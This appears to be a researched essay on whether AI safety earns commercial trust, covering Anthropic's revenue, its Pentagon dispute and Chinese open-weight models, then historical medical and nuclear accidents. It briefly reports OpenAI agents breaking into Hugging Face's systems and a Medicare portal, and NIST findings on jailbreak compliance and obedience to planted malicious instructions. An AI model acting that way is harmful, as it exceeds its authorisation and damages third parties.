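Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, but said the lead could be short-lived.

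Customers' money does pay for new models, the last link in the trust chain. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Investors are unlikely to have put that much into a company without customers. So if safety work brought in even a modest part of the revenue, it helped pay for more capable models.

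### Coding, and a bad third quarter

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's business came from its focus on safety. Kahn interviewed the company's customers and concluded that its models' skill at programming, which it worked on early, was clearly one reason for its success. He concluded that the focus on safety was another, because it gave corporate buyers some assurance that the models were less risky. But a manager who chose Claude because programmers liked it might still mention safety to a journalist, so the interviews may overstate how much safety mattered.

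Menlo's figures allow a rough check of whether safety explains Anthropic's lead. In the same survey, Anthropic had 32% of all business use and OpenAI had 25%, while their shares of the market for writing code were 42% and 21%. If coding made up a third of business use, it would account for 14 of Anthropic's 32 points and 7 of OpenAI's 25. That would leave each company with 18 points, so Anthropic would have no lead outside coding. If coding made up only a fifth of business use, Anthropic would lead in the rest by about 30% to 26%. A bank's lawyers and a hospital's administrators have at least as much reason as programmers to want a safe supplier, so if safety were winning customers, Anthropic's lead should not shrink so much outside coding.

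Axios instead credits Anthropic's early decision to focus on business customers while OpenAI pursued the public. Google's progress also fits poorly with the claim that trusted products win more users. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Few people would pick Gemini for Google's stance on catastrophic risk.

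The third quarter of 2026 gave a clearer test because OpenAI had a very public safety failure in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Australians learned that another OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal. If business customers cared greatly about this kind of safety, some should have moved to Anthropic.

Instead, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Its revenue was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue had grown about 144% the quarter before. An increase of 47% in three months is still fast, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes this mainly to the quality of the models in practical use. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and customers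 had concerns about data retention with Claude Fable. He also mentions claims that business is slow in summer.

Three months is a short time for a large company to change supplier, and the breach did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers. Anthropic had also had smaller incidents, which may have made the difference between the two companies less clear. Even so, the quarter fits Shapiro's account, because customers responded quickly to faults they met in their daily work but showed no sign of responding to a failure that hurt somebody else.

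### Cheap Chinese models in American companies

American companies' choice of Chinese models also suggests that some buyers will pay little for safety they can't observe. Several Chinese laboratories release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

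The chairs called this a security risk, and testers at the American standards agency NIST had already warned about DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When the testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for leading American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider. Newer DeepSeek models may do better, but adoption went ahead after the warning.

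The companies may well be careful about risks to themselves while ignoring risks to others. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send its customers' data to China, or to any AI company. For confidentiality, this may be safer than using an American service. The company can also put its own filters around the model.

Safety rules can push customers this way, as Sacks fears. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, July 2026) cites a CNBC report that an American export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, after which it got limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. Customers who have already downloaded a model's weights don't face this kind of interruption.

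The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. If they are right, companies that chose those models in 2026 because they were cheaper may still be using them when they learn more about the models' faults.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US government for safety and ethical reasons. Because the refusal was public and its date is known, the dispute is the closest thing available to an experiment on whether the public rewards such a stand.

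Anthropic's contracts with national security customers barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the court's opinion.

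The next day Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

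On Saturday, February 28, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios's *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people on social media were calling for a boycott of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that day.

But Claude had been climbing for weeks before the refusal. The table combines US App Store rankings from the local television station KQ2 and from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026).

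| Date in 2026 | Claude's rank | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | 131st | |
| Early February | About 42nd | New versions of Claude's tools; a Super Bowl advertisement attacking OpenAI |
| Much of February | Top 20 | |
| About February 25 | 6th | Hegseth's ultimatum the day before |
| February 28 | 1st | Trump's order and OpenAI's deal the day before |

Claude passed more than a hundred apps before the ultimatum and only five after it became sixth, but those last five places may account for most of the growth in its downloads. If, as a rough rule, the second app gets half as many downloads as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on, then about 84% of the rise in Claude's daily downloads between the end of January and February 28 came in the last three days. The advertisement and the new tools can explain why Claude was in the top 20, but the dispute probably took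 it to first place.

It is less clear that people were rewarding safety. Some wanted to punish OpenAI, and others were taking sides against Trump. Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitment on the day of the ultimatum, with no visible effect on downloads. Few of the people installing Claude that weekend would have read Anthropic's scaling policy, whereas a refusal to take part in mass surveillance is easy to understand and admire.

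### How long the rise lasted

App rankings change daily, so a weekend at the top might have meant little. In early March, Anthropic said that its free users had increased by more than 60% since January and that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. Both figures include the weeks before the dispute.

In April, Claude was still among the ten most downloaded apps worldwide, according to Ariel's *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that Claude had 16.6 million downloads in July, 3.5% fewer than in June and about a fifth of ChatGPT's 77.8 million. Claude's revenue continued to rise, however. AppMagic's estimates are reported in 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), and its revenue figures cover spending through the Claude and ChatGPT phone apps.

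| Phone app revenue | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | $7.5 million | $97.2 million |
| ChatGPT | About $244 million | $312.2 million |
| Claude's revenue per dollar of ChatGPT's | 3 cents | 31 cents |

Many of the new users also stayed. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25% before. To be counted, they must have joined by late March, so the group could include people who came during the dispute. In November, 新浪网's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) gave another firm's estimate that Claude's app had only 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but took in 21.8% as much money, or about 2.7 times as much per user. The 21.8% figure is below AppMagic's 31%, but the firms count differently, so the gap doesn't show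 a decline.

The surge in downloads thus lasted at least two months, and the rise in paying users at least five. The refusal can't explain all of that growth. The dispute persuaded many people to try Claude, but those who paid for it in July did so because they still found it useful, and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By July, its phone app was bringing in about $90 million a month more than in January, enough to match the contract's full value in a little over two months. Even if the dispute caused only a tenth of that increase, that tenth would match the contract's full value in under two years.

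The larger danger was to the rest of Anthropic's business. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The label also affects the department's contractors, which may drop Claude entirely rather than use a separate AI system for defence work.

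Two courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reported. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full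 court had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

The label did not stop Anthropic from growing. Its fastest growth of the year, about 144%, came in the quarter that began four weeks after Hegseth's determination. Anthropic may still have lost some sales because of the label.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

The October 2026 prospectus warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

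Anthropic's IPO filing also treats the company's views on AI regulation and safety as a business risk in themselves, warning that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that this might include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out.

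Lawyers write such lists to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they include almost anything that might go wrong and give no probabilities. EconoTimes reports that the same document also lists the risk that a harmful event could damage Anthropic's reputation and drive customers away. Investors can learn from the document that too much caution may anger politicians and too little may lose customers, but not which is more likely.

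Anthropic says in its IPO filing that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether anyone could really make the company do this if it meant missing a revenue target. He suggests that boards test themselves by working out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost.

Anthropic's published figures allow a crude version of that test. Its revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a 90-day delay had prevented all of that growth, the loss would have been about 4% of the cash it held, which it could afford. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and would still have to pay those bills during a pause. A rival might also use the time to take customers permanently, which in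 Shapiro's terms raises the interest rate at which the company discounts the value of its future reputation.

It is less certain who could order the pause. Sharma notes that under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether its risk assessments and plans are adequate. The board and an independent trust must approve only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' systems being dangerous anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' money against the public benefit. That duty does not specify how much weight each should get. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If a reputation for caution were clearly worth money to investors, Anthropic would have had every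 reason to emphasise that willingness.

Sharma also advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when a supplier weakens its protections, and for the right to end the contract. These terms would partly solve the problem Akerlof described, because a buyer who can't inspect a safeguard could at least leave when the supplier removes it.

### Why people use what they don't trust

If trust drives AI use, people who trust AI less should use it less, and a fall in trust should slow its spread. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, examined both predictions in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among respondents, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

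"Trust" here meant being willing to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but checks every answer could therefore count as a regular user who does not trust AI.

Trust in AI and use of it were correlated across countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and 72% of employees used it regularly at work, compared with 49%. But in the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, people had become less trusting as they used AI more. The comparison between countries has many possible confounders, such as emerging economies' younger populations and faster economic growth. The comparison over time at least follows the same countries, though not the same individuals.

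Programmers show the same pattern. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the share using AI tools or planning to do so rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%, while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. About 49,000 people took part in 2025, down from some 65,000 the year before. Programmers who are happy to ask an AI have less reason to visit the site, so those who still do may be unusually sceptical.

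A tool that is often wrong can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand. An AI system produces an answer in 5 minutes and checking it takes another 10, but if the answer is wrong, the programmer still has to spend the full hour.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | None |
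| 50% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 99%, and nobody checks | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |

A programmer who expects the tool to fail half the time still gains by using it. Greater trust makes each use more valuable, especially once the programmer trusts the tool enough to stop checking its answers. The last row is also the most dangerous case, because one answer in a hundred is wrong and nobody will notice.

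Anthropic's staff worked in roughly this way in late 2025. Kahn describes a study of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who used Claude for about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, because they still had to check the results. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check or where quality mattered little.

Using AI also changes what people believe about it. Someone who has never used a chatbot may think it is nearly always right, and a month of use will correct that. Trust could then fall because the public is better informed, not because AI has become worse. Other people use AI because their employer tells them to, or because it comes with software they already have.

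These explanations qualify the claim that trust wins users more than they refute it. People adopted AI for drafts and quick answers despite distrusting it. But distrust probably does limit how much they let AI do without supervision, and much of AI's remaining economic value may lie in unsupervised work. Customers would need safety they can verify before they allowed that. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. However, people often say such things in surveys and then buy on price, as the adoption of Chinese models suggests.

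In late 2025 Kahn summarised figures showing that AI use at work in America had levelled off or fallen, with one series dropping from 46% to 37% in three months. The explanations he relays are economic uncertainty and managers' doubts that the models raised productivity. Research on reliability would address those doubts better than research on preventing catastrophes.

### Distrust as a political force

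Someone who distrusts AI but uses it anyway can still vote to restrict it. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, far more than the share who avoided using it. People can support a stricter law at almost no risk to themselves, but avoiding a chatbot at work may slow them down or even lose them their job.

Some local distrust is directed at data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over the previous ten months or so. The totals include both cancelled projects and ones that may only be delayed, and some would have run into trouble without any protest.

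Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. They might object to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons, so these disputes are poor evidence of how people feel about unsafe AI. Better safety training would not lower the electricity bills. Dislike of AI can still affect how much inconvenience a town will tolerate. A town might accept more noise if it expected AI to produce cures for cancer than if it expected job losses and rogue agents.

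Customers who distrust OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, but a county that stops approving data centres stops them for both companies, and being careful doesn't earn either one an exemption. Each company therefore bears only part of the harm from public hostility when it behaves recklessly, and gets only part of the benefit when it behaves well. Blocked construction also affects progress more directly than lost sales do, because a laboratory with $131 billion in the bank can keep training models through a bad quarter, but not in a data centre that a county has refused to approve.

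## How medical accidents changed trust in vaccines and gene therapy

When people turn against AI data centres, it hurts careful companies as well as careless ones. Accidents with vaccines and gene therapy also caused distrust, and they happened long enough ago for us to see how far it spread from one product to a whole field, and how long it lasted. We can also use these accidents to test the claim that releasing a technology too early eventually slows it down.

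### Live virus in a polio vaccine

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine after a field trial involving about 1.8 million children. The vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. The trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but not that every company could make it safely in bulk. The manufacturers did not completely understand the killing process, according to Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumps of protein protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, according to Dave Roos of History.com. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that Cutter had not followed Salk's detailed instructions.

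About 400,000 people, mostly young schoolchildren, received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Idaho had 88 polio cases between April and June, when it usually had about 11. Many victims had never received the vaccine. Government investigators reviewed 260 cases, including 94 in vaccinated people, 126 in their relatives and 40 in other people in their communities, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a history from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC).

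The surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, at first suggested that the sick children might have caught polio before their injections. But Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27, about two weeks after the licence, and on May 8 Scheele halted all polio vaccination. By then investigators had traced the cases to Cutter. The government began to release other companies' vaccine on May 13, ending the complete halt after five days.

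The government then tightened its checks on manufacturing, and the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health stepped down. The historian David Oshinsky says in PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago* that no polio vaccine has been contaminated since. Officials also now act on much rarer harms. The CDC recorded polio in about one in 4,300 people who received Cutter's vaccine. In April 2021, American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of serious clotting in 6.8 million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later (Michigan Public, 2021).

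Accounts differ on how the Cutter incident affected public trust. Roos writes that it undermined faith in the vaccine, while Oshinsky thinks it did little to reduce Americans' enthusiasm. In a Gallup poll from April 1955, cited by Marist Poll, 84% of Americans planned to have their child vaccinated, but most of the bad news came later, so the poll cannot show whether trust recovered. The fall in US polio cases, from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, is better evidence. Cases rose and fell naturally from year to year, but a drop that large would have been unlikely if most parents had refused the vaccine.

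The accident may have done more lasting damage through the courts. Treanor writes that the case still affects product liability and the health of the vaccine industry. So an accident can make a technology less attractive to the companies that make it, even if people keep using it.

### A death in a gene therapy trial

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, usually carried by a modified virus called a vector. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a disease in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* points out that he stood to gain little from the trial, which was meant to find a safe dose. He volunteered because he wanted to help others. The vector, an adenovirus, triggered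 a violent immune reaction, and he died four days after the infusion.

Researchers at the time considered adenoviruses reasonably safe, but two monkeys given the therapy in earlier experiments had died of similar liver damage, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had left the monkeys' deaths off the consent form, had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit. The lead researcher also had a financial stake in a company that stood to gain from the work. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human gene therapy trials at the university's institute.

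No gene therapy was on sale in the United States, so the people whose trust mattered were volunteers, regulators and investors. Gelsinger's father wrote in 2001, "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system." *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* starts from this remark.

The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. One altered patients' immune cells to attack leukaemia, and another treated an inherited form of blindness. Part of the delay came from serious scientific problems that the field would have faced even if Gelsinger had lived.

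Researchers had run gene therapy trials since 1990 with little clinical success. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that the gene reached only about 1% of liver cells in Gelsinger's trial, although the same approach had largely corrected the disease in mice. The treatment would probably have helped patients little even without the side effects.

Another danger appeared in trials for children born without a working immune system. These trials used a different kind of virus, a retrovirus, which inserts the new gene into the patient's own DNA. The therapy worked, but in some children the gene was inserted beside one that can cause cancer. Five patients developed leukaemia and one died. After the second case, in January 2003, the FDA halted all trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an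 Update*, so the formal halt lasted about three months of the 18 years, much less time than it took to find vectors that did not cause cancer.

European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, only five years before the FDA. The gap should have been much larger if the American reaction to Gelsinger's death had caused most of the delay. The comparison is imperfect because the death also alarmed scientists and investors outside the United States. But *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, 2023) reported that a liver transplant was still the only cure for Gelsinger's disease.

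Unsolved scientific problems therefore probably explain most of the delay, though the death added some years that nobody can count precisely. Some of that time was useful. According to the review *Gene therapy*, the death and the leukaemia cases slowed development, but the lessons from them contributed to later improvements.

### The dengue campaign in the Philippines

Dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes, comes in four types, and a second infection with a different type is often more dangerous than the first. Dengvaxia, made by the French company Sanofi, was the first licensed dengue vaccine. In people who have never had dengue, the vaccine may act like a first infection, making their first real infection as dangerous as a second, though scientists have also proposed other explanations for the added danger.

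Sanofi's trials produced warning signs before the Philippine campaign. In the third year, the youngest vaccinated children were hospitalized with dengue more often than unvaccinated children. *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* explains that Sanofi could not tell whether age or the lack of an earlier infection was responsible, because it had taken too few blood samples before vaccination.

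The Philippine health secretary requested money for three million doses of the dengue vaccine on December 10, 2015, twelve days before it received marketing approval, according to a timeline from Fondation Mérieux (2019). Vaccination in schools began in April 2016, a month before a presidential election. Later that year, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the vaccine only for places where dengue was very common, as a precaution against a suspected but unproven risk to people who had never had the disease.

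In November 2017 Sanofi confirmed the risk. By then more than 830,000 Philippine children had received at least one dose, and about 370,000 had received all three. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80 to 85% of children in the target group had already had dengue, so the warning applied to the other 125,000 to 165,000 or so. Most of these children would never develop severe dengue, but parents could not easily find out whether their own child was at risk.

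The Philippine government suspended the vaccine in December and threatened to sue Sanofi. Heidi Larson of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told VOA that politicians used the scare to attack the previous government, which had bought the vaccine. Other countries responded by changing their guidelines and the vaccine's label. In May 2019 the FDA approved it for children in affected areas who had a laboratory-confirmed earlier infection. The Philippines could have avoided most of the harm by waiting for Sanofi's analysis and then testing children before vaccinating them.

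### How far confidence fell

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys from before and after the announcement. The 2018 survey covered 1,500 people, according to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. Respondents rated how far they agreed that vaccines were safe, effective and important for children to have. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and the share who strongly agreed that they were effective fell from 82% to 22%.

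These figures include only the most confident answers. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2022) gives the share of respondents who agreed to any degree that vaccines were safe, and the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* adds a figure for 2022.

| "Vaccines are safe" | 2015 | 2018 | End of 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 82% | 21% | | |
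| Agree at all | 98% | 66% (early in the year) | 88% | 83% |

Strong agreement fell by 61 points and overall agreement by 32, so about half of the drop in strong agreement seems to have been a shift to weaker agreement rather than to doubt or opposition. Overall agreement had regained most of its loss within two years. The later dip is hard to interpret because Covid-19 and a strict vaccine mandate came in between.

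The distrust spread beyond Sanofi's Dengvaxia to unrelated vaccines and health services. According to DW, parents refused polio and measles vaccines for their children, and even deworming and eye tests suffered.

### Whether the scare caused the measles outbreak

The Philippines had 20,827 measles cases in 2018 and 48,525 in 2019. The health department partly blamed the scare over the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia. According to *Dengvaxia scare partly to blame for deadly measles outbreak* (2018), a department official said that immunisation rates had fallen below 60% in January 2018, from at least 80 to 85% the year before. Ulep and Uy found that vaccination fell more among richer families, who had also lost more confidence in vaccines, which is another sign that the scare mattered.

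But the official was speaking in March 2018, after four measles outbreaks since December. Philippine children are due their first measles vaccine at nine months, so most of the children at least nine months old who caught measles in December must have missed a dose that was due before Sanofi's announcement.

The country had an even larger outbreak, with 58,848 cases, in 2014, before Dengvaxia went on sale. Only 65% of children born that year received all the basic vaccines, although nearly everyone surveyed in 2015 thought vaccines were safe. Ulep and Uy mainly blame the government for failing to plan, buy and deliver enough vaccine, which left clinics without stock. Many of the children who missed vaccines in those years were still unprotected in 2019. A nationwide catch-up campaign might have reached them, but it did not happen until 2020. *Measles and Rubella Elimination in the Western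 Pacific Region in 2013–2022* links that delay to the 2019 outbreak.

Coverage of another routine vaccine gives a rough estimate of how much the scare contributed to low vaccination. The proportion of children who received three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 72% in 2017 to 65% in 2018. The government's target for childhood vaccination was 95%, so coverage was 23 points short in 2017 and 30 points short in 2018. Even if the scare caused the entire seven-point drop, it accounts for less than a quarter of the 2018 shortfall. The scare probably made the measles outbreak worse, but a large outbreak was likely even without it.

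International surveys also suggest that confidence is only one influence on vaccination. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined 290 surveys from 149 countries. The correlation between the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe and the share of parents who had vaccinated a child was only 0.28. It was 0.45 for belief that vaccines are important. Parents counted as having vaccinated if any of their children had ever received any childhood vaccine, so the measure does not detect parents who skip some doses.

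### Why polio vaccination recovered

The severity of the accidents does not explain the different outcomes. Cutter's vaccine paralysed or killed more than 150 people within weeks, yet polio vaccination resumed that month. Dengvaxia increased a risk that was hard to detect in any individual child, and confidence in all vaccines collapsed.

The speed and candour of the response better fit the difference in public trust. Cutter recalled its polio vaccine within about two weeks of its release, and the government soon named the company responsible. Sanofi confirmed the danger of its dengue vaccine 19 months after the Philippine campaign began, even though its own trials had already raised the possibility. Parents had good reason to feel they should have been told sooner.

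Politics could also explain the crisis in the Philippines. Larson described Sanofi's announcement as a spark that ignited existing political tensions. Other countries received the same warning at the same time and had no comparable crisis. However, blaming politicians draws some attention away from health officials, and one of Larson's co-authors, Kenneth Hartigan-Go, was a Philippine health official when the campaign began. People may have been reasonably angry about a rushed programme, and politicians may then have exploited that anger. Politics also played a part in 1955, when two senior officials lost their jobs. Oshinsky thinks Americans trusted medical authorities more then than after the Vietnam War and Watergate.

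Two other differences could matter as much. Polio frightened American parents, who badly wanted a vaccine. Also, the fault in Cutter's vaccine was limited to its own batches, so parents could switch to another company's vaccine within weeks, whereas Dengvaxia itself was flawed and had no alternative. AI accidents could be of either kind. OpenAI's agents got out through gaps in one company's security, which resembles Cutter's failure. But if an accident revealed a dangerous flaw common to all large models, customers could not avoid it by changing supplier.

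These three accidents are not enough to show which explanation is right. Speed, politics, public demand and the type of fault all favoured polio vaccination in 1955 and all worked against Dengvaxia, so any of them could explain the different outcomes. Gelsinger's death adds little to the comparison because gene therapy was still experimental and did not yet work. Famous cases also give a distorted picture of how often accidents cause lasting damage. People remember thalidomide and Three Mile Island partly because they had such large consequences, while accidents that are soon forgotten rarely become case studies.

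### Seven scares about one vaccine

Comparing scares about the same product removes some of these differences. In *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied scares about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The table shows the share of eligible girls in four of the countries and in one Brazilian state who had received at least one dose.

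| Place | Before the scare | Lowest point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% |
| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Colombia | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Japan | 70–80% | About 0% (2015) | 39% |
| Acre, Brazil | 100% | 42% (2023) | 46% |

The other two countries halted trial programmes, India in 2010 and Mongolia in 2012. India did not start a national programme until 2026, and Mongolia did not start one until 2024.

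In all seven countries, investigators found that the vaccine had not caused the reported illnesses or deaths. Distrust can therefore hold back a technology for more than a decade even without a real accident. This weakens the argument that developers can protect public trust just by making their products safe, although a safe product at least lets officials truthfully deny rumours.

Brazil provides the best evidence that investigating quickly helps. In 2014, girls in both São Paulo state and Acre reported fainting, headaches and leg problems after vaccination. In São Paulo, neurologists and psychiatrists investigated promptly and found that the cause was psychological, and vaccination rates there did not fall in the long run. In Acre, nobody filed an official report of side effects until 2018, and the health ministry began investigating only in 2019. The two states shared a vaccine and a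 national government but differed in other ways. Ellingson and colleagues say that distrust in Acre was particularly strong in religious and low-income communities.

A quick investigation does not always restore trust. Colombia's national health institute reported in February 2015, about nine months after the scare spread, that the girls' symptoms were psychological. Vaccination still fell to 6% the following year. Ellingson and colleagues point to the lack of a communication plan during the crisis. In Japan, government experts found no safety problem in May 2013, but the following month the government suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine under pressure from a campaign group with political backing. It did not restore the recommendation until 2022, and Japan's recovery has been among the weakest.

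Ellingson and colleagues relied on experts who had worked on the vaccination programmes and may give their own campaigns too much credit for the recoveries. They also left out the United Kingdom because its HPV scare did not disrupt vaccination. Because the study excludes such cases, it cannot show how often a scare does no damage, or how harmless scares differ from damaging ones.

The damage from vaccine scares can vary widely even within one country, as earlier cases in Britain show. After a scare about the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s, coverage fell from 80% to 30%, and an outbreak of more than 300,000 cases followed. The false claim in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism lowered coverage in England from 91.8% to 79.9%, according to *The impact of a vaccine scare on parental views*. Coverage recovered in both cases, but *Evolutionary Game Theory and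 Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* shows that this took many years.

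## What it cost to make nuclear plants and software safe after they were built

When Cutter's polio vaccine proved dangerous in 1955, doctors could throw it away and use another company's. The owner of a nuclear power station with a dangerous fault has to repair the station where it stands or lose most of the money spent on it. A company that builds a design in large numbers before anyone knows its faults has to correct each fault many times, often in hard-to-reach places.

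A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975 revealed a fault of this kind. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once because the cables for main and backup equipment ran close together. An engineer can move backup cables on a drawing in an afternoon, but workers in a finished plant may have to cut new routes through thick concrete while the reactor is shut down. American regulators later required the owners of existing plants to separate or protect such cables.

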